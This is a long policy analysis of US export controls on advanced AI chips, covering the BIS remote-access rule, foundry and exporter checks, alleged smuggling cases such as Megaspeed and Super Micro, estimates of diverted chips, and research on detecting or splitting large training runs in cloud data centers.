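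The choice of chip makes little difference because the threshold adjusts for speed. A customer limited to 333 B200s has almost exactly the same peak speed at 16 bits as one limited to 757 H100s. Numerical precision matters more, because chips like the H100 do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. A developer who trained at 8 bits with the same efficiency could reach about 4.7e24 FLOP in 90 days. Training methods have also improved since GPT-4, so a model of similar ability should now take less computation and considerably less than two years to train.

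The threshold therefore does quite well at what BIS says it is for, making it harder for companies from listed countries to train advanced models. A single rental below the threshold cannot produce anything close to the largest current models in a useful time. It can still support research, adapting existing models, and running finished models for a sizeable number of users.

A threshold on access also doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would put its data center far over the threshold while doing about 3.4e23 FLOP. Another could rent 757 of them for the full 90 days and do nearly seven times as much computation while staying under the threshold. BIS might reasonably accept this, because a supplier can more easily find out how many chips a customer will have than how long the customer will use them.

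### The older rule and the 50% test

Chips sent to a data center that stays below 12 million TPP can still need a licence. The 2023 licence requirement in section 744.23(a)(3) covers chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets those words to include chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly, and chips in a data center where it is the exclusive or primary remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the data center's total computing power.

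The two tests catch different arrangements, as some made-up examples show. In each of them, one Chinese company rents H100s from an operator in a third country:

| Size of the data center | Rented by the Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50% of the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s | 120 (1.9 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 50,000 H100s | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | No |
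| 50,000 H100s | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | No | No |

The 50% test covers small data centers that exist mainly to serve one company, and the new threshold covers large rentals inside even larger sites. Only the last arrangement falls outside both. The customer with 757 H100s from the earlier calculation also falls outside both, as long as it uses no more than half of the data center's computing power and other customers from listed countries don't raise the total above the limit.

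BIS maintains that the 2023 rule always implied the 50% test, and that companies that broke the rule should file a voluntary self-disclosure. This reading could expose operators to penalties for rentals they believed were lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban.

BIS's reading has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and if an operator buys a thousand chips to fill an order from one Chinese tenant, it is fairly natural to say that it bought them for that tenant.

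Most of the record points the other way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example in the older text is a cloud or server provider headquartered in China with a site elsewhere, which runs the chips rather than merely renting time on them. The Bureau's May 2026 guidance on this duty did not mention remote users. In it, the Bureau told genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips. An operator who read that in June could hardly have guessed that having a majority tenant from China put it in breach. The case for penalising such an operator looks weak, even if the older text can be read to cover it.

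### What the text leaves out

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States. Installing chips in Texas involves no export to license, and the rule refers throughout to foreign data centers. A Chinese company could rent far more than 758 H100s in the United States without triggering this control, although sanctions or other laws might stop particular customers. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on identity checks would at least have required a record of who such customers were.

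A practical defence of this gap is that American providers are subject to American courts, and the government can investigate them or order them to stop far more easily than it can a provider in Johor. But the government has to know about a customer before it can act, and the new rule gives it no information about customers of domestic data centers. It is also odd that a rental that needs a licence in Malaysia does not need one under this section in Virginia.

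The control also doesn't cover customers with no tie to a listed country, however much they rent. A French or Indian developer can train a very large model abroad without telling BIS, as long as it isn't training the model for a company from a listed country or supplying models to one. This follows from the rule's purpose, but a government that wanted to know about every very large training run would learn little from the rule. The harder cases are customers who hide their ties behind a nominee or shell company.

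A gap remains below the threshold because BIS counts access at one data center or a linked group, and so appears not to add up what a company rents from unrelated operators. The threshold is low, so each further operator can add only about 757 H100s' worth of computing power. It is less clear whether a customer's own software could make two operators' sites "linked". The definition refers to sites that share workloads as a single system, and a training run spread over both might fit that description even if neither operator knew of the other. In that case, the operators could hardly report the link.

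Apart from the recommender exception, the control depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use. A weather forecast for a Chinese shipping company counts the same as a language model. Suppliers therefore don't have to judge what happens inside the machines, which even cloud providers find difficult, but harmless work needs a licence too. BIS can soften this when it decides individual applications, so the effect on trade will depend heavily on how many licences it grants and how quickly.

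### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, reexport and transfer of goods, software and technology. Critics of the rule doubt that the Act covers services. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Kuala Lumpur, the chip stays where it is, and for years BIS told the industry that such rentals were outside its rules.

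The strongest evidence for the critics is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the 2018 Act to restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS backed the bill apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS has now claimed at least part of the power that the bill would give it. The bill has had some bipartisan support but will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

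BIS answers that the rule brings the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as a route for diversion that raises the same policy concerns as sending the chips to China. The drafting partly supports this position, because Section 744.24 requires a licence for moving or transferring hardware, and export law has long allowed BIS to refuse exports because of what the recipient will do with them. Asking Congress for an explicit power also does not amount to admitting that the agency lacks it, since the agency may only want to avoid a lawsuit.

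The answer seems fairly strong for new shipments, where BIS is attaching a condition on use to an ordinary export. Chips already abroad are a harder case, because BIS relies on treating a change of use within a country as a transfer. Its regulations define transfers that way, but applying the definition to a new cloud customer comes close to licensing the rental itself. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) summarises the measure as a control on operators of non-American data centers. The 90-day duty is even harder to defend, since it can apply when neither the chips nor their use has changed.

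The rule's origins have added to the doubts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The officials who must now enforce it may not have wanted it, although its origins do not make it unlawful.

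A new statute that covered remote access directly, whether or not a chip was shipped, could settle the lawsuits and also reach data centers in the United States. BIS's power over rentals now rests on the export or transfer of a chip. Neither takes place at those data centers, so it is hard to see how BIS could extend the same control to them without a new law.

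## Checks on buyers of chips, and how chips are diverted

Advanced chips usually change hands several times between the factory and the data center. US export law gives each seller some duty to check the next buyer, but most sellers never see where the chips end up. Chips can therefore reach a forbidden user or country even if every buyer passed the seller's check.

### Who has to check whom

Nvidia designs its chips, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon. A packaging company, sometimes the foundry itself, then joins the chips to memory. Server makers such as Super Micro install the finished chips in servers, typically eight in each, and sell the servers to data centers directly or through distributors.

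| Step | Who checks | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and packaging company | Who designed the chip, and whether it is powerful enough to need a licence |
| Export | Designer, server maker or distributor, whichever ships the goods abroad | The buyer, the final user, their ultimate parents and the destination |
| Resale abroad | The company that passes the goods on | The same facts about its own customer |
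| Operation | Data center | Who rents the computing power, and who owns or controls those customers |

The data center's duty comes from section 744.24, the November 2026 control on rentals. The duties on exporters and resellers are older.

Sales inside the United States are a weak point. When an American server maker sells to another American company, the buyer becomes the exporter if it ships the machines abroad. The buyer then has the main duty to report the destination, and it may lie about it.

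### The foundry rule

A foundry sees a chip before anyone can smuggle it, but it may not know what the chip can do. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. In its foundry rule of January 2025, BIS explained why this warning had not been enough (BIS, 2025). Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file even when analysis is allowed.

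The 2025 rule reversed the presumption. A foundry or packaging company must now treat an advanced logic chip as a controlled data-center chip, wherever it is going, unless one of these applies:

- BIS has approved the designer.
- The designer is "authorized", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no parent in a listed country, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
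- An approved packaging company, or in some cases the foundry, vouches for the finished chip's characteristics.

Since April 2026 a designer has also had to apply for approval to count as authorized, and that status lapses 180 days after the application. BIS relies on facts that manufacturers can verify. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

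Under the November 2026 rule, a manufacturer can no longer rely on vouching alone if the designer is from China, several other groups of countries or the five countries discussed below. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorized because of their location, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

This is probably the most enforceable check in the chain, since there are few foundries and they need to keep working with American suppliers. It is aimed at designers who disguise a chip or hide who it is for, and does little to stop someone from later sending a genuine Nvidia chip to a prohibited country.

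### Warning signs for exporters

BIS also publishes red flags for exporters. In May 2025 it added one for supplying cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Such training could serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced Computing Items*. A foreign company that did the training could be added to the Entity List.

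In guidance on diversion issued at the same time, BIS also told exporters to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the first chip controls began, and whether a data center could run the chips it ordered.

Checking electricity and cooling is useful because a warehouse can't easily pass for a working data center on paper. The incorporation date is weaker evidence, because honest companies founded in the rush after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 will have dates similar to those of front companies. A careful exporter can ask more questions, but it usually has to rely on the customer for the answers.

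### Licences for five countries

Until November 2026, an exporter could generally send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence if it had no reason to suspect the buyer. BIS now requires a licence for such exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It decides applications case by case, considering national security, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

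Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent don't need a licence, so Google or Microsoft can still equip a data center in Johor without applying. The exporter must instead report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review.

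A licence lets BIS examine a sale before the goods leave, while a monthly report may arrive weeks later. The exclusion seems reasonable if the main worry is local companies unknown to Washington, and American parent companies have more to lose from a violation. The report would not stop a dishonest employee at an American-owned site, but it would give investigators a record to work from.

Malaysia introduced its own permits in July 2025 for moving high-performance American AI chips, including those only passing through the country, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported. Its trade minister has since said that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could help reveal diverted chips, because a server that has gone to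 China uses no electricity in Malaysia.

Smugglers can respond by routing chips through a country outside these five. Taiwan, for instance, is not on the list, and it is one of the alleged routes in the Super Micro case described below.

### Selling H200s to China

While BIS was tightening controls on China's neighbours, it opened a legal route to China itself. Under the January 2026 rule, it considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security set several conditions:

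- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before export.
- The recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list those located in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

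The laboratory confirms figures such as the chip's speed and memory bandwidth. This would catch an exporter who shipped a more powerful chip than the licence allowed, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards. The remote-user condition depends on a Chinese recipient's promises, which American inspectors can't check on site without the Chinese government's cooperation.

Sending Taiwanese-made chips through the United States is also a way for the government to raise money. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the rule to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country before going on to foreign customers. President Trump had said the government would take 25% of the revenue from such sales.

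The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still reviews the application under a presumption of denial. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since American officials have a better chance of inspecting the chips in Malaysia than in China.

### Why the checks weaken after the first sale

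A server maker knows its direct buyer and perhaps the customer named on the order form. After two resales, it usually has only unverified information from documents. In its 2025 rule, BIS described persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Newly created shell companies are not on any blacklist.

The case against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, shows that a signed form may prove little. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). According to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, bought the servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 with papers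 that named permissible users elsewhere. The company allegedly shipped them to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, where shipments required no licence at the time, and others allegedly sent them on to China.

One alleged deal began in January 2024 with an email about a Malaysian company that wanted 70 servers. In a compliance form sent with the email, the company acknowledged the US restrictions. Later that month, Lui allegedly ordered 27 of the servers for about $7.6 million, or $282,000 each. From January to October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

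A shipping company that pays for the servers it transports is suspicious. The manufacturer may never see that payment, but a bank might, so someone has to combine the evidence from export checks and banking checks.

Physical inspections, an obvious remedy for false papers, can also fail. According to the Lui indictment, the conspirators set up dummy servers to conceal where the real ones had gone. Prosecutors allege something similar in a larger case. In March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two colleagues. They are accused of using faked documents to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asian intermediaries in 2024 and 2025, and of using dummy equipment to pass audits. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion.

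If the allegations are true, know-your-customer checks would have been of limited use, because people at the seller were part of the scheme. An auditor also learns very little by counting boxes in a rack. The audit has to establish that the machines work and are the ones the manufacturer sold.

BIS has few people to carry out these checks abroad. In 2023, a single export-control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An inspector also needs the host country's cooperation, and a visit shows only what is on the site that day. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the United States was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

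Courts have not yet tested most of these accusations, and Lui and the Super Micro defendants are presumed innocent. At least one earlier case ended in guilty pleas. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and export offences in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion of chip diversion. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

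The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments published this account on 16 November 2026 without announcing any charges.

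*The New York Times* found that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company at the heart of Jensen Huang scandal*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If both accounts are correct, the supplier's decision to stop selling had little effect, and the government knew about at least some of the shipments.

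On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its first additions to the list in more than a year (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts asked why it had taken so long, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry.

The listing's effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that it will barely restrict Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another US rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware seems right on this point. The five-country rule already required a licence for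 such chips, but the listing changes how BIS reviews applications, from judging each on its merits to presuming refusal.

None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company denies wrongdoing, and an Entity List entry does not establish guilt. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review found no evidence of diversion, although Nvidia had an obvious interest in that result. Megaspeed's large imports may also have an innocent explanation. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that its biggest customer was Alibaba, which could rent the chips remotely under BIS's earlier reading of the rules. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary and that Alibaba calls its listing a mistake.

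An investigator therefore has to find out whether the chips are still in the data centers, which purchase records can't show. The case is about rental if the chips are there and Alibaba is using them over the internet, and about smuggling if they are gone.

### How many chips reached China

Estimates of how many chips are diverted have to rely on incomplete evidence. In an early attempt for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024.

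Grunewald and Fist considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can exaggerate and two sellers may advertise the same goods. Grunewald and Fist therefore used a probabilistic model that accounted for uncertainty in the evidence. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives their estimate for 2024 as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

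Epoch AI's estimate covers a longer period and is much larger. It found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the upper end more than half.

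The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS counts chips in one year, while Epoch AI counts computing power accumulated through the end of 2025. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so newer hardware widens the gap. B200s were reaching China by May 2025, when several Chinese distributors began selling them to data center suppliers. Export Compliance Daily's *1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reported that the *Financial Times* saw contracts from that period that pointed to sales of more than $1 billion.

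Even Epoch AI's lower bound depends on which allegations one accepts. It is close to the number of chips in indictments and press reports, some of which may prove wrong. For example, many supposedly missing chips linked to a company like Megaspeed could turn out to be running in Malaysia.

Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $282,000 per server in the Lui indictment, the difference would buy about 11,000 servers, or roughly 90,000 chips at eight per server. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different valuations, and not every server contains controlled chips. Still, a sixfold gap along a suspected smuggling route is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong.

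Studies of Chinese purchasing records document a much smaller trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). A later C4ADS report (2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one of three likely routes. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 organisations, including military units, shell companies and commercial intermediaries.

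Purchasing records undercount smuggled chips because they cover only buyers that publish their contracts. A private Chinese AI company has no reason to announce that it has bought smuggled servers. The records are more useful for showing who wants the chips, including the military users that the controls were meant to stop.

Legal chip sales to China may soon exceed smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS licensed 879,868 chips for Chinese firms. If all of them were H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, that would be about a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

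However, a licence only permits a sale, and Peters told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. The 50% cap could also delay deliveries. If the licences all covered one product, American customers would have to receive about 1.76 million units before the last Chinese order could ship. Legal H200s might reduce demand for smuggled ones, but they would not replace the B200, which is well above the limit for the easier policy.

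### Before or after delivery

Most of the known cases became public long after the chips had gone. Lui allegedly made his purchases in 2023 and 2024 and was arrested in October 2026. The alleged Super Micro scheme ran through 2024 and 2025, before the arrests in March 2026. In all, the government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

The delay matters because buyers can use the chips as soon as they arrive. At $282,000 a server, $300 million buys about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 chips. If they were all H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their peak, they could finish a training run of 1e26 FLOP in a little over 11 months. An arrest two years later may deter other smugglers, but it would come after the training was finished.

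Public cases make sales checks look less effective than they are. Distributors don't usually announce that they turned away a suspicious buyer, and some buyers never place an order because they expect to be refused. In one of the few public examples of an order drawing attention, agents arrested three people in March 2026 for ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million with allegedly false certificates that the machines weren't going to China, according to BISI. Nobody knows how many more chips China would have obtained without the checks.

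The five-country licences move some of the checking to before delivery. If they had existed in 2024, BIS could have examined the shipments to Malaysia and Singapore in the Lui case before they left. False papers can fool a licensing officer as easily as they can fool a server maker, but the officer can compare an application with other exporters' applications and with intelligence reports, which a server maker never sees.

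## Recognising a training run, including one split among accounts

Checks on buyers and renters can establish who has the chips, but not what the chips are doing. A company with a thousand H100s may be training a model, running a chatbot or simulating the climate. Rules with a threshold in FLOP apply only to training, and a customer who wants to avoid them might disguise a training run or divide it into parts that each look small.

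### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that cloud providers could check much of this without reading anyone's code or data. They interviewed six commercial providers, studied the privacy policies of large and small ones, and sorted the available information into five kinds:

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers disguise it? |
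|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
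| Job | Code, training data, model settings | No | Unclear |

Billing records are probably the most dependable evidence, because a customer can't use chips without ordering them. Machine-level readings are harder to get when a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole computers on which the customer runs all the software. The provider still controls the network and supplies the electricity.

### Estimating the total

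Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has done. The simplest method, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, multiplies the chip-hours billed by the chip's peak speed and an assumed efficiency. A customer who rents 400 H100s for 90 days buys 864,000 chip-hours, which is about 3.1e24 FLOP at full speed or 1.2e24 at 40% efficiency.

A provider with access to machine-level readings can replace the assumed efficiency with measurements, such as how busy the chip's cores are or how much data moves in and out of its memory. Power draw can also help, although it doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done.

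The estimated number of chips needed for a training run depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that 1e26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. With the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second used earlier, the same calculation gives about 38,000 H100s.

Either method gives only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have trained several small models or spent half the time serving users. A low total can therefore rule out a large run on those machines, but if the total is high, the provider still needs to know what kind of work the machines did to tell whether one took place.

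### Telling training from other work

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly steady level and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. The load usually varies more when the model is serving users. Scientific simulations tend to use numbers with more bits than AI does, so counters that record the bit length of each operation could distinguish most simulations from AI work. But providers rarely collect that much detail about individual customers.

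In 2024 there was little evidence that software could make these distinctions. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that was 95% accurate on a public dataset of about 3,000 jobs, but it was distinguishing between ten types of AI model. Researchers had also run most of the jobs in such datasets themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

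Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether they could tell when a chip was training a model. They read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs, which included chatbots, physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work.

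This success has a physical cause. Training first runs the model forwards, as serving does, then works backwards through it to calculate how to change its parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as only running the model forwards on it.

Even a 3.1% false-positive rate can be a problem when honest customers greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 customers say they aren't training models, and 20 of them are lying. At these rates, a single check would catch 19 or 20 of the liars, but it would also flag about 30 honest customers. A provider could reduce these errors by checking for longer before acting, but this would help less if an unusual but innocent job kept triggering the same error.

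Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 different ways, retraining the classifier along the way. When they tested it on a disguise left out of its training, it caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, which ran on single chips and exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Their largest machine had eight chips. Bigger runs should be harder to hide because they produce more network traffic, but nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a cluster of thousands.

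These results depend on counter readings that nobody has altered. A cloud provider can generally trust the readings if it controls the underlying software, but a regulator can't when a developer owns the data center and could alter them. Some researchers have therefore tried measuring electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models that weren't used to train the classifier. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model.

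*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole site might be enough, since a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment. The chips in a large training run work in step, calculating and then exchanging results about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the site's power draw. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise could hide most five-minute stretches, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale training, that disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, or increased it even more.

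All of the site-level data came from a simulation, though, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. One main job also used nine-tenths of the simulated site's computing power. In a cloud data center with hundreds of tenants, the detector would probably miss a customer with 400 chips.

Another approach is to ask customers what they are running and check for activity that doesn't match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 while it was idle or serving a small model, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needs no examples of cheating, but the recordings it is fitted to must contain only permitted work. If the operator trains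 a model during them, the detector may later fail to flag training. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for every chip, a 400-chip customer would set off about 1,100 false alarms a day.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a partly trained model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and uses the scores to adjust the model. *Jet-RL* (2026) breaks each step into generating answers, processing text for scoring, and training. A chatbot service performs the same kinds of computation as the first two. Generating answers takes most of the time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training.

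Developers often update a model on one set of machines and generate answers on another. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines that updated the language model Mellum2 while a larger group generated answers. Software that scored the answers could run on a separate cluster. A provider that classified each machine separately could therefore label most of this training run as serving.

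A provider that looked at the whole cluster would have more evidence. The Mellum2 training machines sent new versions of the model to the generating machines after each update, which an ordinary chatbot service has no reason to do so often. Demand also differs, because the training program launches known batches of tasks while users' requests arrive from outside on their own schedule, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). These signals seem promising, but neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list this kind of reinforcement learning among the work they tested.

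*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Counting total FLOP from billing records avoids part of this problem, because the count includes every chip the customer rented, whatever each was doing. Regulators would still have to decide whether computation used to generate answers counts towards a training threshold.

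### Splitting

Splitting means dividing a large purchase, rental or training run into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. Its counterpart in banking is structuring, which means breaking a large deposit into small ones. The small deposits still add up to the same money, but small computing jobs can produce one large model only if they pass results to each other, which takes time and leaves traces.

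A customer can split a run over time by training for a while, saving the partly trained model and continuing in a later rental. Each rental uses little compute in total, so a provider has to add up the customer's past use to notice the run. The provider also has to watch the rate of use, because a developer needs about 5,300 H100s throughout to finish 1e26 FLOP within 18 months at 40% efficiency. Each provider in the sequence would therefore see a large cluster even if its own share of the total was small.

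Splitting a training run across accounts at one provider is easier to detect. The provider runs all the machines, receives all the payments and carries the traffic between the accounts, so it can compare the accounts without asking anyone else. Heim and colleagues consider detection relatively straightforward in this case.

When a customer splits a run among several providers, each has only its own part of the evidence. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would make this impractical. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation without crossing it. This argument was stronger when a threshold of 1e26 FLOP was above what leading models used. Today a developer would need only three providers to stay below that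 threshold while training a 2e26 FLOP model, which is well below the leading ones.

### A proposal for detecting it

The most detailed proposal for finding split runs is a paper from the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI research. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model.
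- They can record the main technical figures for each job without seeing its contents.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, using customer codes instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because its model would otherwise be out of date.

The provider first compares each job's total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines with a threshold for each. It labels the job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds or the customer says it is training, and as "potentially training" if the job exceeds only one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest a total-operations threshold of 1e24, a hundredth of the figure in the 2023 US order, so that the provider doesn't miss parts of a larger run.

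The second stage combines each customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the jobs' total computation passes the legal threshold, or if their combined rate of computation is high enough to train a leading model in three or four years.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is likely feasible, but they report no experiment. They did not run the method on cloud records, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

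One argument is that a disguise can only add activity to a job. A customer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot service, but can't train the model with fewer operations than the training needs. This is convincing for the totals and rates that a provider gets from its billing records. A large job gets flagged even if it is disguised, so the method relies much less on recognising training than Rahman and Tajdari suggest when they say that it collapses if customers can disguise their work.

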